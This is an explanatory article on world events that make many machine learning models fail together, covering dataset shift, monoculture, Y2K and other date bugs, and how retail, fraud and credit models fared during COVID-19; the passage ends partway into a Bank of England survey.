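# World events that break many machine learning models at once

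## What makes many models fail at the same time

A machine learning model is a program that learns patterns from past examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and shops use them to decide how much bread to order. Chatbots are also models, trained on an enormous amount of text. Any of these models can fail on its own, but occasionally one world event makes many of them fail at the same time.

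The footballer Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in the summer of 2023 is a small, harmless example. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that a model trained before 2023 may still rate Paris Saint-Germain as the likelier answer when someone asks which team Messi plays for. The model did not change that summer, but its answer became wrong in every copy in use, and probably in most rival models whose training text ended at about the same time.

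That mistake had two causes. The first was the transfer, which was a common-mode trigger, meaning one event or condition that reaches many systems at about the same time and can make them all fail. The second was a memory that stops at a certain date and that nobody updates. This is a shared latent flaw, meaning a defect present in many systems that does no harm until a particular condition arises. The simultaneous failure required both. The flaw already existed in 2022, but it caused no errors on this question because Messi was still in Paris. The transfer also could not cause this mistake in a chatbot that searches the news before it answers.

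These failures are hard to detect mainly because they are latent until the world changes. Someone who asked the model about football in 2022 would have been given the right club and had no reason to suspect a problem, because the facts had not changed since the training text was written.

A model is also distinct from its deployments, which are individual installations or uses of it in real settings, such as one bakery's copy of an ordering program. A single model can have thousands of deployments, so news of a failing model may concern one shop or all of them.

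### What the systems have in common

Why would many systems have the same flaw in the first place? Because they share something, and it need not be code.

The most obvious thing models can share is the program itself or, for trained models, the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how a model turns an input into an answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting errors, argues that when institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated. That holds exactly only if the copies receive the same input. If a bakery by the beach and a bakery under an office block use the same ordering program, they feed it different sales figures, so on an ordinary day one may get a bad forecast and the other a good one. It takes an event that affects both bakeries to make their forecasts fail together.

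Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan analyzed it formally in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judges would.

Systems with no common code can still share training data or an assumption. Programmers who had never met stored the year as two digits, so their programs all faced the same problem in 2000. Programs written by AI models can also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's classic experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Five coding agents, running on 23 different models, produced 48 versions of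 one program in three languages, and the researchers found substantial common-mode failure. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems in five languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as a vote among five independent programs would have.

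Buying models from several providers helps less than one would hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that language models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, so the number of providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a finding that errors grow more alike as models become more capable.

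Accuracy alone does not make models alike. Many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* mentions as the "Rashomon effect". But if developers measured the accuracy of all these models on data from the same past period, an event that changes the conditions of that period can make them all fail at once.

Models can also fail together because they share a live input. Ten bakeries might use unrelated ordering programs that all take in the same regional weather forecast. If the forecast is for sun and it rains, all ten throw out picnic rolls that night. Even if nine of them replaced their programs, the next bad forecast would cause the same waste as long as they all still used it. AI agents that act on a common feed of news or prices also risk all reacting the same way at the same time.

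### Why the past has to resemble the present

Training adjusts a model to match the known answers in a set of past examples as closely as possible. It doesn't check whether the future will look the same. Developers usually hold back some of the examples for a test, but a high score is good evidence about new cases only as long as those cases come from the same source as the old ones.

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift, also called distribution shift, as a difference in p(x, y) between training and use. Here p(x, y) is how often each input x occurs with each correct answer y. This distribution can change in several ways, and the names for them matter because the remedies differ.

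In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of answers for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, when a university opens near a bakery, the bakery's customers become younger on average, but customers of any given age still buy the same things.

In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. For example, a larger share of online shoppers plan to return something after Christmas, but shoppers who plan returns still order the same way as such shoppers did before.

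In concept drift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. A trolley with ten kilos of flour used to mean the shopper ran a small café, but in the first COVID-19 lockdowns it meant a family was stocking up.

Label shift, a change in how often each outcome occurs, can cause large errors. Suppose shoppers return one order in ten in autumn, and those who will return something order the same shoe in two sizes 60% of the time, against 10% for everyone else. Out of 1,000 orders, 60 two-size orders are returned and 90 are kept, so a model trained on these figures gives a two-size order a 40% chance of return. In January, shoppers return three orders in ten, but their ordering habits stay the same. Now 180 two-size orders are returned and 70 are kept, so the correct figure is 72%, and every shop that trained its model on autumn data underestimates returns in the same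 fortnight.

In that example, p(y|x) also changed, from 40% to 72%, so on a loose reading it is concept drift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the kinds of shift by the direction of causation. Covariate shift can occur when the input causes the answer, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraud. Label shift can occur when the answer causes the input, as when an illness produces symptoms or the intention to return a shoe leads a customer to order two sizes. They needed such a rule because some published definitions of covariate shift required p(y|x) to stay fixed and at least one required it to change.

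"A Unifying View on Dataset Shift in Classification" (2012) sets aside a harder case, in which p(x) and p(y|x) change together. It describes this case as rarer than the others and, for the time being, "impossible to solve". A war or an epidemic is likely to cause this kind of shift, since it changes both who is shopping and what the contents of a given trolley indicate about the shopper.

The speed of a change also affects whether many models fail together. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes how a lender's old rule for turning income into a credit rating slowly stops working as wages rise over the years, and how a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy can break the same rule at once. (The paper classes the wage example as covariate shift, but if a given income comes to mean less, concept drift would fit at least as well, so the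 line between the terms is still unclear.) Slow drift leaves lenders time to retrain, and because they retrain on different schedules, their models become outdated at different times. Only a sudden change can make them all fail in the same week.

### The average week and the worst week

If 1,000 deployments each fail in 1% of weeks, an average of ten fail per week whether or not the failures are related, because averages add up. Any link between failures changes how much the weekly count varies. If the failures are independent, the count stays close to ten and exceeds twenty only about once in thirteen years. The chance that all 1,000 fail in the same week is then 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is too small to plan for.

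Reliability engineers have a simple way to put the link in. The beta-factor model, which goes back to work in the 1970s on backup equipment in nuclear plants, splits each unit's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. A share β has a common cause that takes down every unit at once. The remaining share, 1 − β, strikes units one at a time and independently. With Q = 0.01 per week and β = 0.1:

- common-cause failure of all units: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per week
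- independent failure of any one unit: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 per week

In an ordinary week, about nine deployments fail. In one week in 1,000, or about once in 19 years, all 1,000 fail. The average is still 9 + 1 = 10 failures a week, ignoring the tiny overlap between the two kinds of failure, but the worst week now has 1,000 failures instead of about twenty.

| Share of failure probability with a common cause (β) | Failures in an ordinary week | How often all 1,000 fail together | Average per week |
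|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | practically never | 10 |
| 1% | 9.9 | once in 192 years | 10 |
| 10% | 9 | once in 19 years | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | once in about 4 years | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | once in about 2 years | 10 |

Past failures can be a poor guide to the risk of a shared failure. With β at 10%, the chance of a shared failure is 0.1% each week, so the chance of going ten years (520 weeks) without one is 0.999^520, or about 59%. During those ten years, about nine deployments would fail each week, and the group would look, if anything, slightly more reliable than independent deployments.

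The worst week matters because help is limited. A supplier with enough staff to help ten bakeries on a Monday cannot help 1,000. Fallbacks can also run short. A fallback is whatever a user relies on when the model is off or distrusted, whether that is a simple rule, an older model or a person. Ten bakeries can each call a retired baker who remembers how much to order for a bank holiday, but there won't be enough retired bakers for 1,000.

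The model is crude because it allows only independent failures or the loss of every unit, while a real event might break a third of the systems. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long records of breakdowns. Hardly any such record exists for machine learning models in a world that has just changed, and the 10% above is an illustration, not a measured value.

### A world event and a faulty update

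Suppliers can also reach every deployment at once, by sending out an update. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a configuration file that made its software look for a 21st input where only 20 existed, which crashed Windows machines around the world; the estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) was 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all those running Windows. The flaw was as latent as they come. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch had been in the software since February, and several earlier files had passed over it safely because none of them used the 21st input. (The fault lay outside the company's machine learning models.)

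A bad software update resembles a world event only in how the failures start. A supplier chooses when to release an update and can test it on a few machines first, as CrowdStrike began doing for these files afterwards. Nobody can test the effects of an election result or a border closure on a few shops first. A supplier can also withdraw a bad update and restore the version that worked last week. After a world event, that version is the one failing because conditions have changed, and the supplier can't change them back.

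### Testing the claim that every model failed

The claim that an event broke every model is hard to establish, so it needs testing case by case. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that the estimated agreement between models beyond what one should expect can virtually disappear, depending on how analysts define independence and which models and questions they count.

Whether joint failures suggest a shared defect depends on how often you would expect unrelated models to fail together. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions, so an actual rate of 8% looks like a sign of a shared defect. But suppose half the questions are easy and neither model misses any of them, while each misses 40% of the hard half. Two unrelated models would then both miss 16% of the hard questions, which is 8% of the total,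 so the overlap would no longer suggest a shared defect.

When a bakery's forecasting programs all fail in the same week, the cause matters little at the time, but it affects how the bakery can prevent another failure. Buying an unrelated program is worthwhile if the programs failed because they were alike, but a waste of money if the week was simply hard for any program to predict.

A claim about every model also needs a list of all the deployments, including the ones that kept working, with the date of each failure and recovery. Without those dates, failures spread over four months can look like failures in a single week when an annual review adds them up. If someone measured the errors at one shop and assumed the rest, the finding applies only to that shop.

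## Y2K and other date bugs

A date bug is a mistake in how a program stores or calculates dates, and it does no harm until the calendar reaches a particular day. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars in the late 1990s checking their computers for the best-known example, the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Programmers had written this software by hand, so there was no training data to go out of date. Y2K is still a useful first case because both causes of the failure are easy to see. The shared latent flaw is a line or two of arithmetic that every copy of the program gets wrong in the same way, and it can be identified far more precisely than whatever leads a language model to mistake today's date. The common-mode trigger is a date known years in advance.

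### Why a two-digit year fails

Businesses used to keep records on punched cards that held about 80 characters each, and leaving the "19" off a year saved two characters. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recalls in Columbia Engineering's oral history of Y2K that many early databases copied the cards. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, calls the two-digit year a sensible choice for the 1960s, when storage was expensive. Programmers kept using two digits after storage became cheap, mainly because they did not expect their programs to last until 2000.

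The payroll software at Berlin's German Opera had to work out the ages of employees' children, because some parents were entitled to a state subsidy. For a child born in 1995, the subtraction ran like this:

- in 1999: 99 − 95 = 4
- in 2000: 00 − 95 = −95

Thomas reports that in 2000, software calculated a five-year-old's age as 95 and refused the parents their subsidy. The software had presumably subtracted two-digit years (00 − 95 = −95) and ignored the minus sign.

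Interest calculations fail in the same way. If someone puts $1,000 in an account in 1998 at 5% simple interest, it should earn $100 by 2000. A program that subtracts 98 from 00 gets −98 years and takes $4,900 out of the account, or pays $4,900 in if it drops the minus sign. A similar error led a video shop in New York State to bill a customer $91,250 for one film, a hundred years of rental at $2.50 a day.

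Programs also compare dates to see which is later. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because 99 is larger than 00, so the old bulletin looked like the newest one.

A program with the Y2K bug fails when it first processes a date in 2000, which may be well before the year begins. Security passes and library cards with expiry dates after 1999 caused trouble throughout the 1990s. In December 1999, card machines that HSBC had supplied to British shops began rejecting valid cards because the machines looked four working days ahead, into 2000. Thousands of retailers used these machines, so they all had the problem on the same day.

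### Longer years and guessed centuries

Date expansion, the thorough repair, stores every year as four digits. This removes the ambiguity permanently, but many programs have to change at once. Peter de Jager, the Canadian programmer whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" made the problem famous, points out in the Columbia Engineering history that a bank might run more than 50,000 programs, and that one program's output is another's input. A bank that lengthens the year in one program has to change every program that reads that program's files, perhaps including its suppliers' programs.

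Windowing was a cheaper fix that left the stored dates unchanged and added a rule for guessing the century. In Thomas's example, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The German Opera's payroll calculation then becomes 2000 − 1995 = 5.

The rule misreads years outside its window, though. A pensioner born in 1915 now has a birth year of 2015, and a 25-year bank loan granted in 2000 appears to have ended in 1925. Two companies that exchange data must also choose the same cut-off, or pivot year. If one company starts its window at 1920 and the other at 1950, the first reads "35" as 1935 and the second as 2035. The repair is also temporary, because a program with Thomas's window starts to misread current dates on 1 January 2020.

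Some organisations avoided both repairs by setting their computers' clocks back. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that this was the usual fix outside the United States and warned that the systems would eventually need a proper repair.

### The bill, and the tests

The total cost of the Y2K work is unknown. The Senate committee cited the US Commerce Department's estimate of $100 billion for American government and business, while the consultancy Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ran from about $200 billion to $500 billion, and the committee traced the highest to a *Newsweek* journalist. Official budgets are firmer. According to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), the Ministry of Defence alone spent about £150 million, and British departments had to check more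 than 300,000 critical systems.

The work was easier to plan because, as the Australian Treasury said, "the timing of Y2K is known precisely" (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*). Engineers could therefore reproduce the date change themselves by setting a clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watching what happened.

Some of the tests went badly. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut an assembly plant in Michigan and turned its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks that the payroll relied on did not work. A Swedish nuclear utility tried the same thing in mid-1998, and the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. When engineers moved the clock forward on the systems of London's Millennium Dome, the error messages scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could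 read them. (Thomas collected these stories from press and industry reports, so the details are second-hand.)

Testing also showed that the danger was small for some equipment. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small industrial computers that control its production lines. About a tenth of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three machines, had a problem. Forecasters had expected 2% to 3% of the chips inside everyday equipment to fail. The Senate committee reported that test results had lowered the prediction to 0.001% by the last quarter of 1999.

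### What failed on 1 January 2000

The Senate committee knew of hundreds of reported problems in the first two months of 2000 and no serious disruption. Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware shut down. Godiva's chocolate shop in New York lost its cash registers and everything else for up to three hours. The committee had gathered the reports largely from news services and could not confirm each one. The committee's list is certainly incomplete, since a company that quietly fixes a fault has no reason to announce it. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them.

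GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the auditors who work for the US Congress, describes a US ground station that stopped processing data from intelligence satellites shortly after midnight Greenwich time on 1 January 2000 and returned to full operation on 3 January. By mid-February, the contractors who handle claims for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 senders, most of whom had not upgraded their software.

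At eight American sites, a system that warns air traffic controllers of dangerous changes in wind showed an error and stopped working. The sites were in several time zones, but the systems all ran on Greenwich time, so they failed together. All were working again within about two hours, and the weather was calm.

Most clocks run on local time, however, which staggered the failures. Paul Ingevaldson, who ran technology for the hardware chain Ace's international stores, recalls in the Columbia Engineering history that the customer display at a shop in Saipan, in the western Pacific, showed the year 1900 just after midnight, when it was about nine in the morning on 31 December in New York. Ace sent a fix to all its stores before midnight reached the United States.

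The worst failure that Thomas lists went unnoticed for months. A laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used a program called PathLAN to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, partly from her age. From 4 January to 24 May 2000, the program calculated ages incorrectly. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that 150 of the 4,000 women tested for nine hospitals were told their risk was low when it was high. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. Staff had noticed the odd results but "just thought it was a different mixture of women coming through".

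Thomas writes that a health visitor raised the alarm after noticing an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, but The Independent, drawing on the official inquiry, reports that a routine audit uncovered the problem. The audit is more likely, because the women took the test between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, and even those tested on 4 January would not normally have given birth before June.

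### Did the repairs work, or was the danger small?

The quiet New Year could mean either that the repairs prevented a disaster or that there was never going to be one. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) makes the best-known case that most of the money was wasted. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had been arguing since before the date change that most organisations should "fix on failure", meaning repair things only after they break.

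Quiggin's main evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. In November 1999 a British Y2K organisation advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries around New Year. Those countries had little trouble. Schools and small businesses that had ignored the problem also reopened in January with few difficulties. Having few computers might explain why poor countries escaped, but Quiggin calls that explanation absurd for Italy.

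He also argued that the failures in 1999 indicated how many would follow. Many organisations began their financial year 2000 during 1999, so their accounting programs already had to deal with the new dates. Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, which left about twice as many for later. No critical system had failed in 1999, so by this reasoning none would fail later. This argument is weaker than the one from Italy, because organisations repaired their critical systems first.

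The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work of more than 170 countries with World Bank money, replied that late starters had spent less because repairs had become cheaper. Repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and automated tools later cut that to a few cents. Late starters could also skip testing the kinds of equipment that others had already found safe. Thomas adds that once a big customer had made a supplier correct a product, everyone else could get the corrected version.

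The center also argued that spending differed less between countries than it seemed. It divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough proxy for its number of computers. As Thomas quotes the figures, this gave $195 per line in the United States and $97 in Italy, a ratio of about two to one. But the center describes the figure as the cost for 1999, and the Americans had been working on the problem for years by then. The Commerce Department's total of $100 billion, divided by the same 172 million lines, comes to about $580 per line. If Italy did most of its work in 1999, the true ratio was closer to six to one, which supports Quiggin's argument.

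Italy did have failures, though. The Senate committee reports that court computers broke down in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari erased its 1999 data, and 20 small-town governments had problems. It also says that more than 15% of small businesses in France had some malfunction. These failures could be serious for the people affected, such as those with cases before the court in Bari, but they were far from a national emergency.

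Quiggin also answered the argument about late starters. If Italy could safely borrow other countries' work, he argued, Australia could have done the same and saved much of the A$12 billion it is said to have spent. That reasoning works for one country but not for all of them, because someone had to pay for the tools first.

The two sides are partly arguing about different machines. The tests with the clocks turned forward are the best evidence because they show what unrepaired systems did, which a quiet New Year cannot. They found faults in large, custom-built systems such as Chrysler's plant and the Swedish reactor, but hardly any in ordinary equipment with a chip inside. Quiggin accepted that a few critical systems needed repair in advance. He objected to the work on everything else, and he was surely right about microwave ovens and fax machines.

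It is harder to judge how well "fix on failure" would have worked for large systems. Someone has to notice the failure, which took more than four months in Sheffield, and people have to be free to fix it. Small businesses could find help in January 2000 partly because banks and utilities did not need the same programmers at the same time.

In *Y2K*, a blog post for the 25th anniversary, Quiggin wrote that the question will probably never be settled. He noted that almost nobody had done a serious study of the costs and benefits, and that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

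### Leap years, leap seconds and GPS weeks

Date bugs continued after 2000. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players froze at startup. The player stored the date as a count of days since the start of 1980. To find the year, it subtracted 365 days for each ordinary year and 366 for each leap year until 365 or fewer were left. On the last day of 2008, a leap year, 366 were left. The program subtracted 366 only when more than 366 days were left, so it looped forever. Microsoft advised owners to let the battery run down and restart the player after noon Greenwich time on 1 January, when 367 days would be left and the calculation would work again. Toshiba's Gigabeat S players, which used the same clock software from the chipmaker Freescale, also froze.

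The 366th day of a leap year had caused failures before. Thomas quotes an account of an aluminium plant whose control program subtracted the day of the year from 366. On 31 December 1996 the result was zero, which the program could not handle, and it shut the plant down. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the shutdown in time and overrode the program by hand.

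In 2012, the trigger was a leap second, which timekeepers occasionally add to keep clocks in step with the Earth's slightly irregular rotation. They had announced months ahead that it would fall at the end of 30 June. In many versions of Linux, the operating system on most web servers, one internal clock missed the adjustment and ran a second ahead of the others. When a program tried to sleep for a fraction of a second, the system woke it immediately because the scheduled time had already passed. Programs repeated this in a loop that used up the processor's time. Reddit and Mozilla had trouble, and so did the reservation system that the airline Qantas used, which left staff checking passengers in by hand. Resetting the clock or restarting the machine fixed the problem.

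GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number, which the original signal stores in ten binary digits. The number counts from 0 to 1,023, so it returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. It reset in August 1999 and again on 6 April 2019, when New York City's municipal wireless network went down for days. Most receivers kept working because their makers had used a form of windowing, in which the receiver assumes that the date falls within the 1,024 weeks after its software was written. Such a receiver handles the GPS reset correctly but gets the date wrong once its own 1,024 weeks have passed. A receiver with software from 2010 will go wrong around 2029, probably without its owner expecting it.

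Y2K windows ran out in the same way. The Senate committee had warned of this in 2000, and Thomas said in 2017 that no one knew how many such systems were left. On 1 January 2020 parking meters in New York stopped taking cards, and workers had to update the software on each one in person. Unpatched copies of Splunk, a program that companies use to search their computer logs, stopped recognising dates with a two-digit year. Both faults came from software that could not handle dates after 2019, though not necessarily because of a Y2K repair.

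### 2038

The next big date is 19 January 2038. Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in 32 bits, one of which is the sign. The largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647, which the count will reach at 03:14:07 Greenwich time that day. One second later it will wrap round to a large negative number, which represents a date in December 1901.

The possible repairs resemble those for Y2K. Programmers can expand the field to 64 bits, enough for about 290 billion years, or reinterpret the same 32 bits as a number that is never negative, which is another window and postpones the problem to 2106. A programmer of embedded systems, the small computers inside other equipment, commented under Quiggin's anniversary post that he was already making both kinds of change.

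The Senate committee did not expect 2038 to cause widespread problems, partly because Y2K had taught people to look out for such dates. That forecast has largely held up for mainstream software. Most computers sold today store time in 64 bits. The core of Linux supported 64-bit time on older 32-bit machines by 2020. In August 2025 Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, switched every version except the one for old 32-bit PCs, which it keeps mainly to run old programs.

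The systems still at risk in 2026 were mostly equipment that does not get regular updates, such as industrial controllers, and old files and databases that still store dates in a 32-bit field. Some will fail before 2038 because they have to handle later dates, just as card machines failed in 1999.

An attacker can also trigger a date bug early by changing a device's clock. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about gauges that monitor fuel tanks at filling stations. Anyone who could change the clock on one of these gauges could set it past the limit and lock out its users. Chrysler had set clocks forward in the same way in 1997 to test its own plant.

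## Retail, fraud and pricing models during COVID-19

Engineers had tested their systems before Y2K, but they could not do the same for COVID-19. In late February and March 2020, people changed what they bought within days, while the models that ordered stock, ranked products, screened card payments and scored borrowers still relied on patterns from before the pandemic. The change in shopping is well documented, but the model failures are not, because few companies published their error rates. Electricity grid operators published far more.

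### Less than a week on Amazon

Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego are normally among the most common searches on Amazon. Heaven (2020) reported in *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models*, an MIT Technology Review article, that products related to COVID-19 filled the top ten in several countries in less than a week at the end of February. Rael Cline, the head of Nozzle, the London consultancy that supplied the data, said this took five days. In the week of 12 to 18 April, all ten of the top searches on Amazon.com were still for masks, disinfectant, hand sanitiser or paper products.

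The peak came first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States, and slightly later in Britain and Germany. A retailer with shops in Milan and Manchester could have used the Italian figures as a short warning for its British shops.

Nozzle's search counts are strong evidence that shoppers in many countries changed their behavior abruptly and for the same reason, which is what a common-mode trigger requires. Nozzle didn't measure model errors, so its data don't show how many models failed.

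### Empty shelves and stock forecasts

A simple stock forecast averages recent sales. Suppose a shop sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week, and its program orders the average of the last four weeks' sales. During a week of panic buying, customers want 400 packs, so the shop is 300 short. If an emergency delivery arrives and the shop sells all 400, the next order rises to 175, but customers now have full cupboards and want only 60, so the program orders too little and then too much. If no delivery arrives, the till records only 100 sales, the data omits the unmet demand for the other 300, and the program orders 100 again.

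Bulk orders broke the automated inventory system of a company that supplies sauces and condiments to shops in India, according to Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy. Sharma told Heaven that the system had never been trained on such a spike. He did not name the company or say how large the error was.

Instacart is an American firm whose workers pick up groceries for customers who order online. It has no warehouse stock of its own to count, so it uses a model to estimate the chance that a worker will find each item on the shelf. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported in Fortune that the model's key metric fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March. By 9 June it had recovered to about 85%.

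It is unclear whether Instacart's drop from 93% to 61% was a fall in its model's accuracy, as people usually describe it. Vanian's article in Fortune described the figure as the accuracy of a metric for how many items workers find in the store, and Fortune updated the article the same afternoon with more information about the company's metrics. The 61% might be the share of predictions that turned out right, or it might be the "found rate", the share of ordered items that workers found. A later company article, *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, treats the found rate as central. If the 61% is the found rate, the number of missing items rose from 7 to 39 in every 100 ordered.

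The predictions got worse under either interpretation. Empty shelves alone need not lower the found rate, because if the model had predicted that the toilet paper was gone, the app could have hidden it and customers would not have ordered it. But the found rate doesn't count the opposite mistake of hiding items that are in stock. So without knowing which metric the 61% refers to, we can't treat it as the share of all the model's predictions that were correct. Both figures come from the company, and the 85% was read off a graph.

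The model recovered slowly mainly because Instacart had been training it on several weeks of reports from workers, who marked each item as found or not found. If "several weeks" means four, only 18% of the examples came from the new conditions five days after the panic began, compared with half for a ten-day window. Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine learning director, told Vanian that the company cut the window to at most ten days, accepting less data so that it would be fresher. Instacart also updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and its engineers readjusted the model's settings. In the week before the article, the protests over the death of George Floyd had changed shopping patterns again and closed some stores.

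Instacart later found a faster remedy that did not involve retraining. The app shows an item only if its estimated chance of being on the shelf is above a threshold. If the estimates become too high, staff can raise the threshold for a particular retailer, place or type of product, which hides doubtful items while the model adjusts. Customers then have fewer items to choose from, and some of the hidden items are actually in stock. This works as long as the model still ranks items roughly correctly, because a higher threshold does not help if the sold-out items have the highest scores.

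The same weakness appeared in later shocks. Instacart reported that cancellations for missing items also jumped during floods in New York and shortages of baby formula and tampons, though on a smaller scale than at the start of the pandemic. These shocks were regional or limited to a few products, so most of the model's predictions presumably stayed reliable.

### Recommendations and advertising bids

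Stitch Fix, an American clothing company, uses a model to suggest clothes to thousands of human stylists, who choose what to send each customer. When customers began working from home, sales of yoga pants, leggings and similar clothes rose 350% in one quarter. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) quotes the company's director of data science, Tatsiana Maskalevich, on how the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes while the model was out of touch. The 350% measures the change in demand, and the company gave no figure for how bad the suggestions became. Stitch Fix had an unusually good fallback because its stylists were already handling every order, so it didn't need to find thousands of people in a hurry.

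When someone searched for a games console, Amazon's algorithm would normally favour sellers who paid Amazon to store and deliver their goods. By the spring Amazon's warehouses were overloaded, and Cline told Heaven that the algorithm now seemed more likely to favour sellers who made their own deliveries. Cline was inferring this from outside the company, and Amazon had not confirmed it. If he was right, the change would have been a deliberate adjustment rather than a failure.

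It could still upset other companies' models, which had learned how Amazon's pages used to work. Sellers on Amazon buy advertising space through automated bidding programs that set a price for each click. Suppose a seller makes $5 on each sale and one in ten people who click will buy. A click is then worth 50 cents. If delivery slips from two days to three weeks and only one in fifty buys, a click is worth 10 cents, and a program that ignores delivery times will pay five times what it is worth. According to Cline, the promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether a click would lead to a sale. Nozzle was advising its clients to change their algorithms accordingly, a service it sold.

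Other reports describe the same problem in models that process text. Joelle Pineau, then one of Facebook's heads of AI research, said in September 2020 that the company's translation systems lacked the pandemic's new vocabulary. Sharma described an investment adviser whose program based its recommendations on the mood of each day's news. Because nearly all the news was gloomy, the advice was bound to be skewed, but Sharma didn't say whether anyone lost money.

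### Fraud detection held up better than expected

Many fraud detectors score how far a payment departs from the cardholder's habits. Large purchases and unfamiliar shops raise the score, and if the score is high enough, the bank blocks the payment or checks with the customer. A sudden change in everyone's shopping should therefore cause many false alarms.

Featurespace, a British company that makes such detectors, reported that this mostly hadn't happened. Its founder, David Excell, told Heaven that people were still paying for Netflix and shopping on Amazon but had stopped buying expensive things or spending in new places. He called this "a contraction of their old habits". The payments most likely to look suspicious had disappeared, and the model had already processed many like the rest. The distribution of inputs had shifted a long way, but mostly towards payments that were easy to classify.

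Garden equipment and power tools were the exception, and Featurespace's engineers had to step in for those. If a detector blocked one in five legitimate mid-priced purchases of this kind, a rise from 50 to 500 such purchases a day would increase the number blocked from 10 to 100, even though the detector had not changed. Featurespace gave no figures for its false alarms or for the fraud it missed.

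Nearly all the people quoted in these two articles had a commercial interest in what they said. Pactera Edge, whose slogan for the spring was "automation is in tailspin", earns money by repairing AI systems. So does the consultancy Accenture, whose Lan Guan described AI to Pressman as a "living and breathing engine"; Sharma had used almost the same phrase to Heaven four months earlier. Phrasee, a firm that generates marketing copy, promoted its human checks by explaining how its staff had banned phrases such as "going viral". Excell had the opposite incentive, since a maker of fraud detectors would rather not announce that they had failed. These incentives don't make the accounts false, but the evidence that stock forecasts broke while fraud detectors held up comes from people who stood to gain from saying so.

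### Payment holidays and the Bank of England survey

Credit models estimate how likely a borrower is to miss payments, usually from income, debts and past payments. During the pandemic, lenders offered payment holidays, which let borrowers stop paying for some months without the usual record of a missed payment. A record with no missed payments therefore no longer necessarily meant that the borrower had kept paying.

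In an ordinary year, 20 of a lender's 1,000 mortgage borrowers might be unable to pay, and the lender records 20 borrowers with missed payments. In 2020 perhaps 60 cannot pay, but 50 of them take a payment holiday, so the lender records only 10, half the usual number, even though three times as many borrowers cannot pay.

During the payment holidays, an older model that takes unemployment into account would forecast far more missed payments than lenders recorded, so it would look too pessimistic. A model retrained on the 2020 records would be worse, because it would learn that high unemployment goes with good repayment. Instacart fixed its model with recent data, but for a lender, recent data could be the most misleading available, and the lender would find out only after the holidays ended.

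The Bank of England made the best attempt to count the models that performed worse during the pandemic. In August 2020 it sent a voluntary survey to the financial firms it supervises, and *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reported the results that December. Seventeen British banks and nine foreign banks with British operations replied, and together they held about 88% of UK bank assets. Six insurers also replied, but the Bank left them out because they were too few to represent the industry.

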